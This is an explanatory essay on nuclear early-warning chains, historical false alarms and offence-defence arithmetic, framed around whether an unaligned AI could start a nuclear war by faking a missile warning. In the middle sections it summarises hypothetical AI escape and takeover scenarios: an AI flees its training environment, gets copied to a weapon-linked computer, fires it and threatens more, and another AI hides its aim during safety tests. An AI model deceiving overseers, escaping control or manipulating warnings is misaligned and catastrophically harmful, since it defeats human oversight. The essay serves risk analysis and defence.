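# AI and the risk of nuclear war by false warning: attack, defence and trust near nuclear command

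## How do nuclear early-warning systems work, and who decides on their warnings?

Nuclear early-warning systems are the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect a missile attack and report it to leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union built them during the Cold War so that each could learn of an attack while the missiles were still in the air. The systems also created a new way for a war to start, because a state that believes it is under nuclear attack may fire its own weapons even if it is wrong. Anyone who can make a state believe this may therefore cause a nuclear war without owning a warhead. Strategists call it catalytic nuclear war when a third party deliberately starts a nuclear war between two states.

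That third party could be a government or an AI system. An unaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and operators did not intend. An aligned AI reliably does what its legitimate operators intend, and might help protect the networks that an unaligned one would attack. What either could do near nuclear weapons depends largely on how a warning travels, who has to believe it, and how many minutes they have to decide.

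### From the rocket's heat to the president

The American early-warning chain is the best documented. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, procedures and equipment that warn leaders, let them decide and carry their orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing paper for members of Congress, reports that NC3 has, by some estimates, 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

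In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, gives a minute-by-minute timeline for a Russian missile fired from a silo at the United States. About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the rocket's hot exhaust. The engines burn for four to seven minutes, after which there is no plume to detect. According to *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Knight-Boyle, 2025), satellite data goes to ground stations and then to three headquarters: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado Springs; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

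By the fourth minute, the warning crews at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 STRATCOM document that describes how crews make this judgement. They first have to tell a launch from the aurora, solar glare, known satellites and other background. Then they work out from the missile's position and heading whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies, and pass the result to the command centres. According to the STRATCOM document, crews can adjust how readily the system reports, but the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

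Short-range missiles overseas leave their targets so little time that regional commanders prefer a fast report to a certain one and accept more false reports, whereas the standard for reporting an attack on North America allows almost no error. The same satellites provide both kinds of warning, and Hayes points out that a fault in a shared sensor or ground station could affect both at once. He cites a figure of six to 20 missiles detected in an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, and hundreds in a day during recent wars. Because crews see so many real launches, much of their work is judging what a rocket is for.

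If confidence is medium or high, officers open a conference call and add people roughly in order of rank. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that the call builds from the bottom up, with the president joining last and only if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would bring the president in immediately. Officers at this stage consider intelligence and politics as well as sensor data, and they are more likely to call the president if the country is already in a crisis with an adversary. On Blair's schedule, the president joins the call between minute four and minute nine. At about minute nine, the STRATCOM commander describes the threat, lays out the possible responses and recommends one.

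Ground radars detect the missiles only after that, between minutes ten and fifteen. So the president may hear a recommendation on how to retaliate before radar can confirm or contradict the first sensors. Blair allowed about seven minutes, up to minute 17, for the president to ask questions and choose. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate of less than ten minutes.

### From the president to the launch crews

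Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. Advisers may be on the line, but the president need not consult them. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, though officers must refuse an illegal one. A military aide always stays close by with a briefcase, the "football", which holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president reads out a code from a card, the "biscuit", which serves only to prove the president's identity to the command centre. Officers there turn the president's choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the time of launch and the codes that unlock the missiles. Knight-Boyle estimates that this takes them about one minute.

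Launch crews then open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. Land-based missiles stand in squadrons of 50, with five two-person crews to a squadron. The crews turn their keys together at the set time, and each crew's turn counts as a vote. Two votes are enough to launch the missiles, even if all six officers in the other three crews refuse. The missiles can leave their silos within about two minutes of the order, while submarines need about 15 minutes to launch theirs. Nobody can recall a missile in flight. On Blair's timetable, the American missiles leave between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

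All the checks after the president's decision concern the order. Codes establish that it came from the president, and the keys ensure that no officer can fire alone. Launch crews in underground capsules do not know why the order came, and Knight-Boyle stresses that they have to trust their superiors to have done their jobs properly. If a false warning convinced the president, there would therefore be hardly any further check on whether it was true. Anyone trying to start a war this way would have to convince the warning crews, a few senior commanders and the president, but not the launch crews.

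A missile from a submarine close to the coast leaves less time for all of these steps. The Congressional Research Service puts its flight time at about half the 30 minutes that a land-based missile from Russia needs. Coastal radars would detect it sooner than they detect a missile coming over the Arctic, but if the other steps took as long as they do in Blair's timeline, a missile with a 15-minute flight would land two minutes before the president had finished choosing. Staff would have to shorten every step, and most of the time cut would probably be the president's time to think. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs, which Knight-Boyle quotes, of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope.

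### Two kinds of sensor

The main technical protection against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles must both detect an attack. The two kinds are infrared satellites and radar. A 1980 US Senate report described how a satellite registers the heat of a missile's burning motor and a radar then tracks a solid object. The main US warning radars are in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts and have a range of about 3,000 miles.

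The rule works because the two kinds of sensor fail for different reasons. Solar glare can confuse an infrared sensor without producing a radar echo, and a radar can malfunction without creating a plume of hot gas. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of sensor falsely showed an attack on one day in a thousand, and that these faults were independent. Both would then show a false attack on the same day about once in a million days. This calculation no longer holds if a single cause can affect both warnings, such as a fault in a computer that handles data from both sensors, or someone deliberately feeding false data to both.

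When one sensor reports an attack and another reports nothing, the crew has a strong reason to disbelieve the alarm, provided they know that the silent sensor is working and covers the right area. According to Hayes, STRATCOM's 2011 instruction rated a system green if it covered at least 75 per cent of a threat area, yellow if it covered between 25 and 75 per cent, and red below that.

Dual phenomenology guides the people who assess a warning, but the president may order a launch without waiting for the radar data. Dual phenomenology also works better against some weapons than others. Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the US coast would probably go undetected for their whole flight. Hypersonic glide vehicles can change course after they separate from the rocket, so crews may be unable to predict their targets. Neither satellites nor radar can distinguish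 a nuclear warhead from a conventional one. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official with long experience of nuclear planning, told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning can be very high but that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

### Launching on warning or waiting

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. The argument for it is that attackers know where the missile silos are, so missiles left in them may not survive. The alternative is a second strike, which means waiting until after the attack and retaliating with whatever forces survive, above all the submarines at sea. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, has traced the American debate back through the Cold War. In a 1968 history, Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, favoured launch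 on warning as an answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. The Carter and Reagan administrations later wrote the option into the war plan and official policy.

US forces still stand ready to launch on warning, though no rule requires a president to do so. In 2022 the Biden administration confirmed that presidents need not rely on this option, because enough weapons would survive an attack to strike back, Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Waiting gives a president time to find out whether the attack is real, but if it is, nuclear weapons will hit American cities or bases before the president responds.

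Critics doubt that the choice would feel free. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina argued that the whole posture pushes a president towards launching, because missiles not launched in time would be lost. Defenders of prompt launch, whose case the Congressional Research Service summarises, answer that the option strengthens deterrence and that a president would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. The last point is convincing in ordinary times, but much less so during a war with a nuclear power, when everyone on the call may already half expect an attack and a false warning would do the most harm.

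Nuclear command must ensure that weapons always work when the president orders their use, and never otherwise. The Department of Defense includes both requirements in its account of what NC3 is for. They conflict, because an extra lock or code helps prevent a launch without an order but can also fail when the order is genuine. Officials have put great effort into the locks since the 1960s, and Knight-Boyle rates the chance of a launch without a presidential order as extremely low, though Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly sent out a practice launch order as a real one. But a launch on a false warning could start a war by mistake while meeting both requirements, since the order would be authentic and the missiles would work as designed.

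Keeping a human in the loop, which means that a machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it, has much the same limit. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, and officials repeated the commitment in 2025. Because it includes "informing", the commitment covers the warning as well as the launch. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current US warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the data. Those operators can stop a machine that obviously malfunctions, but they offer less protection when it shows them false information that looks plausible.

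### How Russia, China, India and Pakistan differ

Russia's situation is the most similar to that of the United States. The two countries have nearly all the missiles that are ready to launch within about 15 minutes of an order. Flight times are also similar. An American land-based missile would take around half an hour to reach Russia, and one from a nearby submarine would take much less. Russia has Perimeter, a Soviet-built system for sending the order to retaliate if the leadership is dead.

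Russia's early-warning satellites are a weak point, though how weak is hard to tell from outside. In December 2025, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, an independent project that follows Russia's arsenal from open evidence, reported in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) that perhaps only one satellite was still working, down from three in March. It inferred this from the satellites' orbits, which were no longer being corrected. By 1 January 2026, the project had posted that the satellites "may not be dead yet" (*Blog archive*). Its reference page, *Early warning*, now lists four that may have been operational in January 2026. Four would be enough to watch all potential launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten.

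Even if the higher count is right, Russian crews are worse placed than American ones. Radar can still warn them, but later, which leaves less time to decide. Gaps in satellite coverage also make the lack of a satellite alarm weaker evidence that nothing was launched. If there is a radar alarm but the infrared satellites show no launch, an American officer has good reason to suspect the radar, while a Russian officer has to consider whether the satellites missed the launch.

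China is moving towards launch on warning. It has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and as recently as 2023 most of its strategic forces were not on a launch-on-warning footing. In its 2025 report on Chinese military power, the US Department of Defense assessed that China now has several large radar stations and infrared satellites that can detect incoming intercontinental missiles and support what Chinese strategists call an "early warning counterstrike". The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* judges it unlikely that China would automate the retaliation. However, Chinese experts are interested in combining data from different kinds of sensor, and are optimistic that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. If a leader receives a single combined result, the software may hide a disagreement between satellite and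 radar, which the dual phenomenology rule is meant to expose.

Some analysts expect that if China had to respond to warnings faster, Communist Party leaders would have less time to deliberate and so would lose influence to the officers who run the warning system. China also gives other countries' warning crews little help in interpreting its launches. It reportedly gave the United States little advance notice of a submarine missile test on 6 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

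India and Pakistan have agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, which removes one source of confusion. US intelligence agencies nonetheless wrote in 2026 that relations between the two "remain a risk for nuclear conflict", according to the Congressional Research Service. Far less is publicly known about their warning systems than about the American ones. Neither country is known to have a constellation of infrared warning satellites. Analysts have generally assumed that both store many warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, but India's missile submarines make that assumption less certain.

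Warning time also depends on distance. Delhi and Islamabad are about 700 kilometres apart, and a simple ballistic calculation puts a missile's flight time between them at roughly seven minutes. On the American timetable, that missile would land before the STRATCOM commander had begun to brief the president. A state with so little time can hardly wait for two kinds of sensor to agree and then fire before impact. It can either keep enough weapons safe to retaliate afterwards or act on signs that come before any launch, such as troop movements, intercepted messages and informants' reports, which are easier to misread than a radar track.

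## What does the offence-defence balance mean for nuclear weapons and their warning systems?

Anyone trying to start a nuclear war with a false warning is in a contest with the people who guard the warning system. The usual measure of such contests is the offence-defence balance, which is how easy attacking is compared with defending, at equal cost or equal skill. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its classic form in 1978. He asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. When attacking is cheaper than defending and striking first gives an advantage, even states that only want to be safe have reason to arm heavily and attack early.

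Most later work still defines the balance in terms of cost. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1 and favours the defender.

Nuclear weapons don't fit this scheme neatly. Jervis accepted that no state could stop a large nuclear attack, but argued that attacking still made no sense because the victim would destroy the attacker in return. The threat of retaliation therefore works much like a strong defence, in that states can protect themselves fairly easily and neither side gains by attacking first. But the argument assumes that the attacker fears retaliation, whereas a third party who sets two nuclear states against each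 other is counting on retaliation.

The contest over warnings is therefore different from the contest between missiles and interceptors and from the one between a first strike and the hidden forces it has to destroy, though it is easily confused with both.

### Interceptors and disarming strikes

Missile defence against a large arsenal favours the attacker, increasingly so as both sides build more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses a simple model in which the defender divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting and the defender fires two at every missile, 4 per cent of the missiles get through. That is four out of 100 or 20 out of 500, even though the defender uses five times as many interceptors against the larger attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe had a warship in mind, but the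 result is worse for a city, since one nuclear warhead may destroy it.

A missile defence that worked could also be dangerous. The newsletter The Course Correct counts anti-ballistic missiles among the defensive technologies that can be "incredibly destabilising". Rivals of a state that could shield its cities would know that it might attack without fearing retaliation.

In a disarming first strike, by contrast, the attacker has to destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview for the podcast of 80000_Hours (2026), the two scholars from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, explained why AI will probably not change this. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors to look for submarines, but seawater blocks radar and the submarines are very quiet. It could also search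 satellite images for mobile launchers, but crews can hide them under netting or surround them with decoys. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and these chances were independent, at least one submarine would survive about 40 per cent of the time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker also cannot rehearse the strike against the real target.

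Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the opposite view. According to Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), he expects superintelligent AI to find an adversary's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes how a country might gain that ability by automating AI research, turning a small lead into a very large one, and using that lead to develop new weapons. He also gives the main objection, that a mostly successful attack could still leave the adversary with dozens of warheads to retaliate.

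The sceptics make the stronger case about any existing technology. Their case is weaker if AI advances faster than states can adapt, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this could open dangerous "windows of vulnerability". They consider a cyberattack on command networks the most plausible route, although it might only delay retaliation.

Fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if the strike would fail. Goldstein and Salib expect that a government worried about a rival's AI might give more people the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically. They warn that such measures would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. The measures could also make deliberate deception easier, because fewer people would have to believe a false warning before a launch.

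### The arithmetic of entry points and layers

If a defence has 100 separate entry points and each blocks 99 per cent of attempts, the chance that all 100 hold against one attempt each is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. An attacker who needs only one entry point and tries each of them once therefore gets through about 63 per cent of the time.

If an attacker must beat four independent layers, with a 10 per cent chance at each, a single attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. But an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts without being noticed also has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This matches the earlier result because in both cases the attacker can expect one success on average.

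These figures are illustrative, and so are the variations below.

| Defence | What the attacker does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 entry points, each blocking 99% | Tries each once | 63% |
| 100 entry points, each blocking 99.9% | Tries each once | 10% |
| 10 entry points, each blocking 99% | Tries each once | 10% |
| Four layers, each beaten 10% of the time | Tries once | 0.01% |
| Four layers, each beaten 10% of the time | Tries 10,000 times, undetected | 63% |
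| Five layers, each beaten 10% of the time | Tries 10,000 times, undetected | 10% |
| Four layers, with guards who notice 1% of failed attempts and then shut the attacker out | Keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught | 1% |

Closing 90 of the 100 entry points helps about as much as making every one of them ten times harder to get through. Detection helps even more. Guards who notice only one failed attempt in 100 cut the attacker's chance of ever getting in to about 1 per cent, however many times it tries, because they will probably catch it long before an attempt succeeds. This assumes that catching the attacker once ends the campaign. A human intruder might go to prison, but an AI system running in many copies could start again elsewhere.

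An extra sensor can help either the attacker or the defender, depending on how the sensors' reports are combined. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of fooling each of two independent sensors. If either sensor can raise the alarm alone, the second gives the attacker another way in, and the chance of causing a false alarm rises to about 2 per cent. If both must agree, as under dual phenomenology, the second adds a layer of defence and the chance falls to one in 10,000. But requiring agreement also makes a real attack easier to hide, because the attacker need only blind one sensor. Officials who are most afraid of missing an attack will be tempted to act on one sensor. The second sensor also gives no protection if its report comes too late, as the radar data may on Blair's timeline.

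Layers must also fail independently. If one attempt in 1,000 hits a flaw that opens all four layers together, the attacker's chance on each attempt rises from one in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. Roughly 900 attempts would then give a 63 per cent chance of success. The shared flaw adds about ten times as much to the attacker's chance as all the separate flaws combined, so finding and fixing it reduces the risk more than strengthening any single layer.

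The figure of 10,000 also assumes that the attacker starts again from the outside each time. If it can keep its place after beating a layer, it needs an average of ten attempts per layer, or about 40 in all. An intruder who stays hidden inside a network has this advantage, but loses it if defenders regularly search for intruders and remove them. Repetition helps only if each attempt has a fresh chance of success, so resending a message that a filter always rejects doesn't help the attacker.

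An attacker may get thousands of tries at preparing a false warning but only a few at carrying out the deception, because some layers of a warning system are much easier to attack repeatedly than others. An intruder might quietly probe a supplier's computers for years, but a false missile track has to appear in front of a crew, and every failure gives the crew something to investigate. Everyone who has to believe the warning must also do so within the same few minutes.

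### Can one breach defeat the whole defence?

Safety engineers often compare layered protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but something gets through only where the holes line up. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) argue that layered protection can fail against hostile AI. Under their "single domain theorem", if the attacker wins in just one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, "offense breaks defense in its entirety". In their hypothetical example, an AI escapes from its training environment and persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. It then fires the weapon and threatens to do so again.

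The claim is true almost by definition, because it covers only domains that are "sufficient". It leaves open whether any single domain is sufficient. For a false nuclear warning, skilled hacking might make missiles appear on a screen, but it would not necessarily change what a separate radar showed, or convince a commander who saw no political reason for an attack. The essay includes a story in which layered defences work. An invented AI system passes its safety tests while hiding its real aim, but network monitors detect odd traffic to industrial machinery, a separate monitor detects its unusual use of computing power, and people isolate it in time. The story is fiction, so it is no evidence that real layers would hold, but it does show why the failure of one defence need not mean that all of them fail.

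The single-domain claim is more worrying where layers share a weakness, such as a computer that handles data from both satellites and radars. One ability can also defeat several layers. An AI that was extremely good at deceiving people might deceive a contractor, a warning officer and a general. These people would look like three separate safeguards on an organisation chart, but their chances of failing would be linked. otto.barten and Martin judge that cyber conflict moderately favours the attacker at present and that the balance in persuading individuals is unclear, though they describe these ratings as speculative.

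### What happens as both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that when attackers and defenders both acquire better AI, which side benefits depends on how capable each already is. They modelled a search for software flaws in which an attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each side finds them at random. If both find two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws, because the defender has probably missed most of what the attacker found. If both find five, the number rises to 2.5. If both find eight, it falls back to 1.6, and if both find all ten, it is zero.

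More effort therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe give a similar explanation for border fortifications. Attackers can easily go round a wall that covers half a border, so finishing it more than doubles its value. The pattern appears when the defender can fully protect each point and has enough resources to protect them all. In their general model, as in the single-domain claim, losing at one point can be enough to lose overall. Their result is more hopeful because the defender may eventually protect every point.

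Warning computers might suit this kind of defence. Software that changes slowly contains a limited number of flaws, and a defender with good enough tools could find nearly all of them, provided it had access to the code and new code did not add flaws faster than the defender removed them. AI tools might also lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender. People seem harder to protect in this way, since a person has no list of flaws to find and fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe left the question of attacks that deceive people to future research. Their model also has only one round. They suspected that further rounds would not usually change the pattern but had not explored this in depth, so the model offers little guidance on an attacker who tries repeatedly.

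Some critics, such as M. Tabarrok in a 2023 essay, argue that the offence-defence balance rarely changes. The history of land warfare only partly supports this. Firearms ended the long advantage of medieval fortresses, and machine guns and trenches later gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Europe's leaders did not recognise this in 1914 and planned for a short war of attack. The lesson for AI may be that the balance does shift, but people judge it poorly before a war tests it.

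*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) challenges the assumption that a stronger offence always leaves states worse off. In the paper's model, states do worst when the offence has an intermediate advantage, because they then need to arm heavily to deter attack. When the offence is very strong, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. This doesn't make false warnings less worrying, because a nuclear exchange between major powers would not be small, quick or cheap.

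The Course Correct raises a more useful objection, that there is no single offence-defence balance. Each balance is specific to an attacker, a defender and an aim, and a defence that improves one balance can worsen another. In its example, a country builds walls against one neighbour, which makes it safer for a second neighbour to use biological weapons because the disease is less likely to spread back.

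A third party who wants to use a false warning to start a war between two nuclear states needs to deceive only one of them and can choose which. Better protection for American warning networks would not help Russian crews with few working satellites, or officers in India and Pakistan with only minutes to decide. It might lead the attacker to target them instead.

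## How have false warnings been caught, and would a deliberate one be caught too?

No public record shows anyone faking a nuclear attack to start a war, so the evidence on how warning crews would react to one comes from the many accidental false warnings. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conference calls that American command posts held to judge possible warnings.

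The calls had three levels. Duty officers held a missile display conference when a sensor picked up something that needed explaining. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have added the president.

In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine ones and 69 about possible threats. Crews were therefore weighing a possible attack about every five days in 1979 and every two or three days in early 1980. Only four cases in those 18 months led to a second-level conference, and nobody had ever convened a third-level one. Only one of the four involved real missiles, which a Soviet submarine force had fired in training.

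Even a second-level call could be frightening. On 3 October 1979 a coastal radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, the national security adviser's military assistant, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he later said the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

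### The test data of 1979 and the faulty chip of 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and in the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which is still the best-known explanation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that explanation a distortion. NORAD was testing software on its warning computers, and the simulated attack somehow reached the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

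Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to declare that no attack was under way. On Blair's timetable for a Russian missile, the commander of the nuclear forces would start briefing the president about a minute later.

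The alarm ended when NORAD contacted the radar sites, whose crews saw no missiles. Officers had doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were calm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a separate $16 million test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Meanwhile, test data entered the live system twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. The causes were a computer that matched a simulated target to a real one and an operator in Australia who set a switch wrongly, according to memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). A general was monitoring each test, and staff recognised both errors quickly.

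NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to show that the lines were working. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip set off alarms by replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Early on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles, then 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, then soon afterwards 220 more that had supposedly already landed. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off, although NORAD had by then confirmed there was no threat. The senior officers' conference ended after 32 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President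 Carter.

Officers had decided within minutes that the data was wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and screens at different command posts showed different attacks. NORAD's own screens, which received their data by another route, never showed any missiles. Engineers then installed a program to catch the error if it returned. The error did return on 6 June, but the program missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines again during an alert that lasted 17 minutes.

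The most alarming story from this period is hard to date. In his memoirs, Robert Gates, later defense secretary, repeated an account by Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. In it, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates's mention of an exercise tape fits November, but the 3 a.m. call fits June better, since SAC's false display began at 2.26 a.m. Washington time.

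### Petrov, the Norwegian rocket and Hawaii

In both American cases the error arose in the computers that handled sensor data, so checking the sensors directly could reveal it. On 26 September 1983 the sensors were wrong. Shortly after midnight, Soviet satellites reported one missile launched from the United States, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had lined up with the satellites' orbits and looked like rocket exhaust.

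Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, judged the alarm false because he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles and did not fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radar showed nothing after several minutes, but it could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so it could not have ruled out an attack at first. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors that the alarm was false or did not report it at all, but in either case it went no further. The alarm came at a tense time, three weeks after the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

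On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a real rocket rising off northern Norway that resembled an American submarine missile. It was carrying instruments to study the aurora. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers established within minutes that the rocket was flying away from Russia, and it came down in the Arctic about 24 minutes after launch. Specialists still disagree about how much danger there was. GCRI's *New Paper*, a post on the website of a research institute on global catastrophes, counts the incident among the times when accidental war came close.

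On 13 January 2018 a state emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile alert to phones across the islands. The system did not require a second person to approve the alert. The US military knew within minutes that its sensors had detected no missile, but the state took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. A missile from North Korea would have arrived in about 20. The alert never entered the nuclear chain of command, so it is weak evidence of whether officers would have believed it. It does show that a false warning can reach more than a million people without any sensor giving a false reading.

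### Safeguards or luck?

Hart and Goldwater thought the system had "worked properly" in June 1980, because people had recognised that the electronics had produced false information. They considered SAC's decision to start the bombers' engines prudent, because many more decisions would have been needed before an attack. Brown likewise assured Carter that human safeguards left "no chance" of an irreversible mistake. In Warrior Maven, Peter Huessy, who defends keeping land-based missiles, cited the senators' report to argue that talk of a near miss was "greatly exaggerated", since no missile attack conference had ever met.

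The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the same alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also thought that officials blamed a cheap chip or the wrong tape to avoid admitting design flaws in parts of the command system. He argued that such accidents are normal in a system this complex, and that every alarm that ends well encourages officials to think the system is foolproof. Around the time of his own early-morning call, Odom argued against launching missiles quickly on electronic warning because the systems were "just not good enough", according to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive.

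The optimists have the better case about the American alarms. Several things contradicted each warning, and much more would have had to go wrong before anyone fired. But those alarms came on relatively calm days, while Petrov's came at a tense time. Petrov, whose assumptions about a first strike happened to be right, stopped the warning. Another officer might have passed it on, and nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have responded.

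The absence of an accidental nuclear war so far is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Suppose the chance of one had been 1 per cent in every year since 1960, when the first American missile-warning radars were in service. The chance of getting through the 66 years to 2026 without one would still be about 52 per cent. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) makes a similar point about the Cold War's proxy conflicts, attributing the absence of a war between great powers to management that was "sometimes barely successful" rather than to low risk.

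In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to quantify the danger using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would lead the United States or Russia to mistake a false alarm for an attack and fire. They assumed that some of these events occur at random around a steady average rate (a Poisson process). The model requires three main estimates: how often the two countries have a crisis, how often false alarms occur, and how likely leaders are to launch in response. In the appendix, they assumed that warning systems and procedures had stayed much the same since about 1975, and acknowledged that there is little public data on how often the conference calls took place.

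The estimate of what leaders would do is the weakest, because no leader is known to have faced a false alarm that the experts believed. A simplified calculation shows how much the risk of accidental war depends on such estimates. The senators' four second-level alarms in 18 months come to about 2.7 a year. If 1 per cent of such alarms fell during a crisis and leaders fired in 1 per cent of those cases, the risk would be roughly one in 4,000 a year. If both figures were 10 per cent, it would be about one in 40. These percentages are illustrative and do not come from Barrett and colleagues. RAND, a research organisation, reported in 2016 that the US government did not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk.

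A Poisson process also assumes that nobody chooses when the alarms occur. That is reasonable for alarms caused by sunlight on clouds or faulty chips, but someone staging a false warning could wait for a crisis.

### How much to believe an alarm

Bayes' rule shows how an alarm should change the estimated chance of an attack. It multiplies the odds of an attack before the alarm (the prior odds) by how many times more likely the alarm is during an attack than at other times. All the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose each of two sensors detects a real attack 95 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm one time in 1,000 when there is no attack.

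Suppose that on an ordinary day the prior probability of an attack is one in a million. Out of a billion such occasions, 1,000 would be real attacks, and one sensor would detect 950 of them. It would also give about a million false alarms. So when that sensor reports an attack, the chance that it is real is only about 0.1 per cent.

If the sensors fail independently, both would detect about 902 of the 1,000 attacks, and both would falsely report an attack about 1,000 times. A double alarm would therefore have a 47 per cent chance of being real. If a manipulator could also trigger both sensors together once in 10,000 occasions, this would add about 100,000 false double alarms and reduce that chance to 0.9 per cent.

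The right-hand column of the table repeats the calculation for a crisis in which officers already put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent.

| What the sensors report | Ordinary day (prior of one in a million) | Crisis (prior of 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, no report yet from the other sensor | 0.1% | 91% |
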